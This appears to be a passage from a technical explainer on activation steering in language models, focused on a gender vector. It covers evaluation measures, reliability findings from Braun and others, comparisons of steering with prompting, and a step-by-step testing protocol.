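The classification is harsh, because no output counts as a success. The largest category consists of outputs faulted for changing more of the sentence than necessary, but a counter-narrative is supposed to contradict the original claim. The replies about autonomy and about people of all genders excelling in science and technology are both reasonable. The five outputs that kept the negative claim are more serious failures, because they removed the gender and applied the insult to everyone. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan suggest that this happened because they computed the direction from the last token only, which left bias in the activations of earlier tokens.

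Every output began with "People of all gender identities", which could be an effect of the vector, the prompt or both. The paper gives no unsteered outputs, and a small model with a strict prompt might make some of these mistakes without steering. The fused words are the most likely to come from steering, because unsteered models rarely drop the spaces between words. The researchers also saw repetition loops mainly at high coefficients, and recommend values between about 0.6 and 1.2.

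## Evaluating whether steering works

A steering vector can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Suppose a researcher adds a female-minus-male vector to six prompts that the model continues with "she" or "he". The table gives the logit difference, which is the score for "she" minus the score for "he". Greedy decoding picks "she" when this difference is positive.

| Prompt | Before steering | After steering | Change |
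|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The logit difference rises by 1 on average, although half of the prompts move towards "he". The flip rate is 33 percent, because the pronoun changes for prompts 1 and 5. Those two flips go in opposite directions, so the model writes "she" for three prompts both before and after steering. With sampling, the average probability of "she" rises from 45 to 57 percent. All of these figures are correct, but only the last column shows that the vector works on some prompts and has the opposite effect on others.

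### What each measure misses

The logit difference has no sampling noise and shows changes too small to alter the text. However, it compares only two words, so steering can widen the gap between "she" and "he" while a third word becomes the most likely. Steering can also change a pronoun without changing the character's gender in the rest of the text, as with the father in GPT-2's stories who called "her" his little boy.

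The flip rate measures changes that a user would see, but it also depends on how close each prompt was to flipping before steering. In the table, prompt 2 moves by 3 without flipping, while prompt 5 moves by only 1 and flips.

Benchmark scores make studies easier to compare, but each score combines results from many questions, so gains on some can hide losses on others. A score can also rise for the wrong reason. For example, a bias vector may improve a model's BBQ score just by making it answer "Cannot be determined" more often.

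Researchers usually evaluate free text with a trained classifier or another language model. Either method can give flawed text a high score. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries towards positive sentiment and found that the model sometimes added good news that wasn't in the source. A sentiment classifier counts such a summary as a success. Their readability measures also gave conflicting results once strong steering had damaged the text.

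Human readers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but their ratings cost more, so samples tend to be small. Readers can also overlook invented facts unless they check the source. Their own stereotypes can affect their ratings too. For example, a rater might call a story more "female" because steering turned its main character into a nurse.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Braun measured how often steering backfires in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions. Each dataset tests one tendency, such as seeking power or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each, Braun computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs of prompts, added it with α = 1, and recorded the effect on 500 other questions:

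$$\Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m_{\text{unsteered}}(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the logit of the answer that shows the tendency minus the logit of the other answer. If $\Delta m(x)$ is negative, steering made the answer that shows the tendency less likely relative to the other answer.

The vectors worked on average, but about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets, and 50 percent is what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect. Even in the six most steerable datasets, it was 9.5 to 22.5 percent, depending on how Braun wrote the prompts for computing the vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, also reports that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect.

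A change of −0.01 counts the same as a change of −3 in these shares, so some of the failures may be trivial. The answer format also causes part of the problem. Braun cites earlier evidence that models are biased towards particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", and that this explains some of the variation between inputs.

None of the 36 datasets concerns gender, race or age. Four concern social attributes in a broader sense. One tests whether the model presents itself as politically liberal, and three test whether it subscribes to Christianity, Hinduism or Islam. Two more test opinions on social questions: opposition to LGBTQ rights and the belief that abortion should be illegal. The other 30 cover personality traits, moral theories and the model's attitudes as an AI, such as its willingness to accept new goals. The questions in all 36 are about the model itself, so even the political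 and religious datasets don't test how it treats people. A gender vector could be more or less reliable than the average in this collection.

### Predicting reliability from the contrast sets

Agreement among a contrast set's individual difference vectors was one of two properties that predicted how well a dataset would steer. Braun measures it by the vectors' average cosine similarity with the final vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs on which steering shifted the model in the wrong direction.

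Agreement also shows up in the vector's length, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If every pair's difference has the same length $L$, the average cosine similarity is exactly

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L}.$$

In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the final vector, which corresponds to an average similarity of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, so the similarity would be below 0.25. The three matched pairs in the worked example have a ratio of 1.1, which makes them much more consistent than real data.

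The other predictor is how well the two contrast sets separate when projected onto the vector, measured by the discriminability index $d'$. If the sets overlap, adding the same vector to every activation can't move most of them from one side to the other without moving some too far. This explanation makes sense, but both results are correlations from one fairly old model. Braun suggests that agreement, separation and reliable steering may all occur because the model has a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

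High agreement can also be misleading. Braun found that adding an instruction or worked examples to the prompts made the individual differences agree much more closely, but the vectors steered no better. If every female prompt begins with "Answer as a woman", the differences will agree partly because those prompts share an instruction. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing attributes within one prompt format than for choosing between formats.

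Braun takes the similar results from all seven prompt formats as a sign that better training prompts can't fix an unreliable vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) seems to contradict this. Across three models and four kinds of task, changing only the source of the activations substantially changed how often steering succeeded, and the strongest signals came from points where the model was about to produce the target behaviour. The two findings may be compatible, since Braun read the activation at or just before the answer letter in every format, and the choice of token could matter a lot even if the wording before it matters little.

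Geometry also seems informative for steering methods that don't use difference-of-means vectors. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that geometric measures helped predict how easily sparse autoencoder features would steer, while a measure of which features tend to be active together was an unreliable predictor.

### From multiple choice to free text

On a multiple-choice question, a vector only has to change one token, and the question often has the same format as the prompts used to compute the vector. In free text, the effect has to last for hundreds of tokens, and the model can respond in ways that no answer option covers.

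Steering for social attributes can improve a model's score on a bias benchmark without making its open-ended text much less stereotyped. FairSteer, which steers only when a classifier predicts a biased answer, produced a large but probably overstated gain on BBQ in Llama 3, while stereotyping in the model's open-ended text barely changed.

Difference-of-means steering can work in free text. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from 100 contrasting samples per attribute and used them to steer summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and the vectors controlled sentiment, topic and readability at every size. Toxicity barely changed until the steering strength α exceeded about 2, and then the summaries tended to collapse into repeated toxic words. A toxicity classifier would count these outputs as successes, even though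 they were no longer usable summaries.

Those vectors came from pieces of text rather than answer letters, and the study didn't test them on multiple-choice questions. It therefore shows that free text can be steered, but not that good multiple-choice results predict successful steering of free text.

### Comparison with prompting

The simplest alternative to steering is to ask the model for what one wants. *AxBench* (2025) compared the two using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept ($C$), how well it followed the user's instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

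$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores zero.

Prompting averaged 0.894, ahead of every steering method tested. Difference of means averaged 0.239, and the best steering method, which learns its vector by training, averaged 0.543. But difference of means had the highest average of any method at detecting concepts. It ranked a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it about 94 percent of the time. The weights of a trained linear classifier detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, scoring 0.098.

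The concepts came from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many of these labels describe particular words more than broad ideas such as gender. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also note that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a valid concern when using the comparison to learn about a model's internals, but it doesn't matter to someone who just wants a certain kind of text. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results from sparse autoencoders by labelling the features more carefully, but prompting still worked better.

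By 2026, some steering methods scored higher than prompting on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* trained vectors to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt makes to the activations. The table compares its best results with those of prompting and plain difference of means. The trait scores are averages across evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, measured where steered text was as coherent as prompted text.

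| Test | Prompting | Difference of means | Best trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench*, Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.871 |
| *AxBench*, Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |
| Traits, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 95.8 |
| Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Traits, Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

The trait results also help explain why difference of means does so badly. Training the vector instead of averaging activations, but still adding it at a single layer, gave scores of 49 to 57. Adding trained vectors at every layer gave 84 to 96, even though each layer's vector was the same at every token. So the choice of vector and the restriction to one layer seem to matter more than the use of a constant vector.

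The broadest comparison so far is less favourable to steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. It measured side effects on many areas, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals and social bias. Some steering methods made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those methods had larger side effects overall.

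On the smaller model, difference of means raised the concept rating by 0.31 out of 2 and lowered the fluency rating by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered fluency by only 0.01. When the researchers switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the vector's effect on the concept stayed the same, but it lowered fluency by 0.58, more than twice as much as in English, so a test in one language could miss much of the loss of fluency.

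Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is late for the smaller one because it has only 26 layers. In *AxBench*, difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of that model and 0.178 at layer 20, so steering at an earlier layer might have worked better. Even the layer 10 score, though, was less than half of what prompting achieved.

These benchmarks all test whether a method can *add* something to the text. For a similar task with gender, such as making a character a woman, prompting should be hard to beat because the user can simply ask for it. Removing an attribute's influence can be harder to do by prompting. In the hiring study, telling the models not to discriminate left gaps that editing their activations nearly eliminated.

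### When steering is still worth using

Steering is most useful for testing causes inside a model. A classifier can show that activations contain information about gender, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by changing the activation along one direction and observing the output, whereas rewriting the prompt changes many things at once. In a careful version of this test, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computed the vector from half of its items and steered the other half with greedy decoding. It also included a run with α = 0 to check that the steering software reproduced the original model's behaviour. A positive result shows that the direction *can* affect the output but, as in the mortgage experiment, it doesn't show that differences of ordinary size along that direction do.

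Steering also makes the strength of an effect easy to vary, and in small models it can have a stronger effect than prompting. In Llama 3.2 1B, Braun and colleagues measured the average sentiment of news summaries on a scale from −1 to 1. The neutral prompt gave −0.08, and an encouraging prompt raised it to 0.27. Steering gave 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong, but prompting harmed the text less.

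Steering and prompting also work well together. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a coefficient α of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to around 0.5, while α = 0.5 was enough with an encouraging prompt. Braun and colleagues consider moderate steering plus prompting the best compromise between control and quality. At larger coefficients, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did.

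### A protocol for a gender vector

Suppose a researcher wants a female-minus-male vector that changes the gender of characters in short texts. The thresholds below are a matter of judgement, but the researcher should choose them before seeing any results.

1. Compute the vector from about 250 matched pairs, choose the layer and dose on a second set of prompts, and keep 500 more for the final test. With 500 prompts, the estimated share that moves the wrong way is accurate to about 4 percentage points. Include at least two tasks that look nothing like the original pairs, such as filling in a pronoun and writing a story about a person with a given job. The vector fails if it works only in the format it came from, or if most of its effect disappears on the final prompts.

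2. Run the model without steering, once with ordinary software and once with the steering software at α = 0. Under greedy decoding, the two sets of texts should match, apart from rare near-ties. If they often differ, the comparison is invalid until the researcher finds out why, because a later "effect of steering" could come from the software.

3. Steer at doses of about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in both directions. Positive doses should make female words more likely and negative doses male ones, with the effect growing until the text starts to deteriorate. It is a failure if both signs push the same way, or if the effect appears only at doses that already make the text incoherent.

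4. Repeat the test with 20 placebo vectors, computed after shuffling the gender labels, and 20 random ones, all rescaled to the same dose. A vector with no real content would beat all 20 placebos only about once in 21 attempts. If the gender vector's effect falls within the placebos' range, there is no good evidence that its direction matters.

5. Give the unsteered model a one-sentence instruction that the character is a woman, and compare the results at equal text quality. Test the instruction and the vector together as well. As a writing tool, the vector fails if the instruction does the job equally well with less damage. If the aim is to test what the model represents, losing to a prompt is not a failure.

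6. Plot the change in logit difference for every prompt, and report how many moved the wrong way and how far. A share near half means that the vector has no consistent direction of effect. A much smaller share can still be a failure if the exceptions have something in common. If 5 percent of prompts backfire and nearly all of them are about surgeons, the vector doesn't work for surgeons.

7. For free text, sample many outputs per prompt, because chance alone can make a good vector look unreliable. Suppose steering raises the probability of a female character from 50 to 60 percent on every prompt. With 10 samples per prompt before steering and 10 after, about a quarter of the prompts will seem to move the wrong way. With 100 samples, about 7 percent will. The result fails if it disappears or changes sign with a new set of random seeds.

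8. Measure fluency, general knowledge and how far the vector moves the activations along separate directions for age and occupation. Compare these with the unsteered run and with placebos at the same dose. A loss of more than, say, one point on MMLU would be a failure, as would characters who become younger or change jobs when only their gender should change. Repeat the fluency check in every language that users will write in.

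9. Ask several people to read a random sample of steered and unsteered texts without knowing which is which, and to identify each character's gender. If they can't tell the difference, the vector has failed, whatever the logits show. If they often disagree with the automated judge, the researcher needs a better judge before trusting its scores on the remaining texts.
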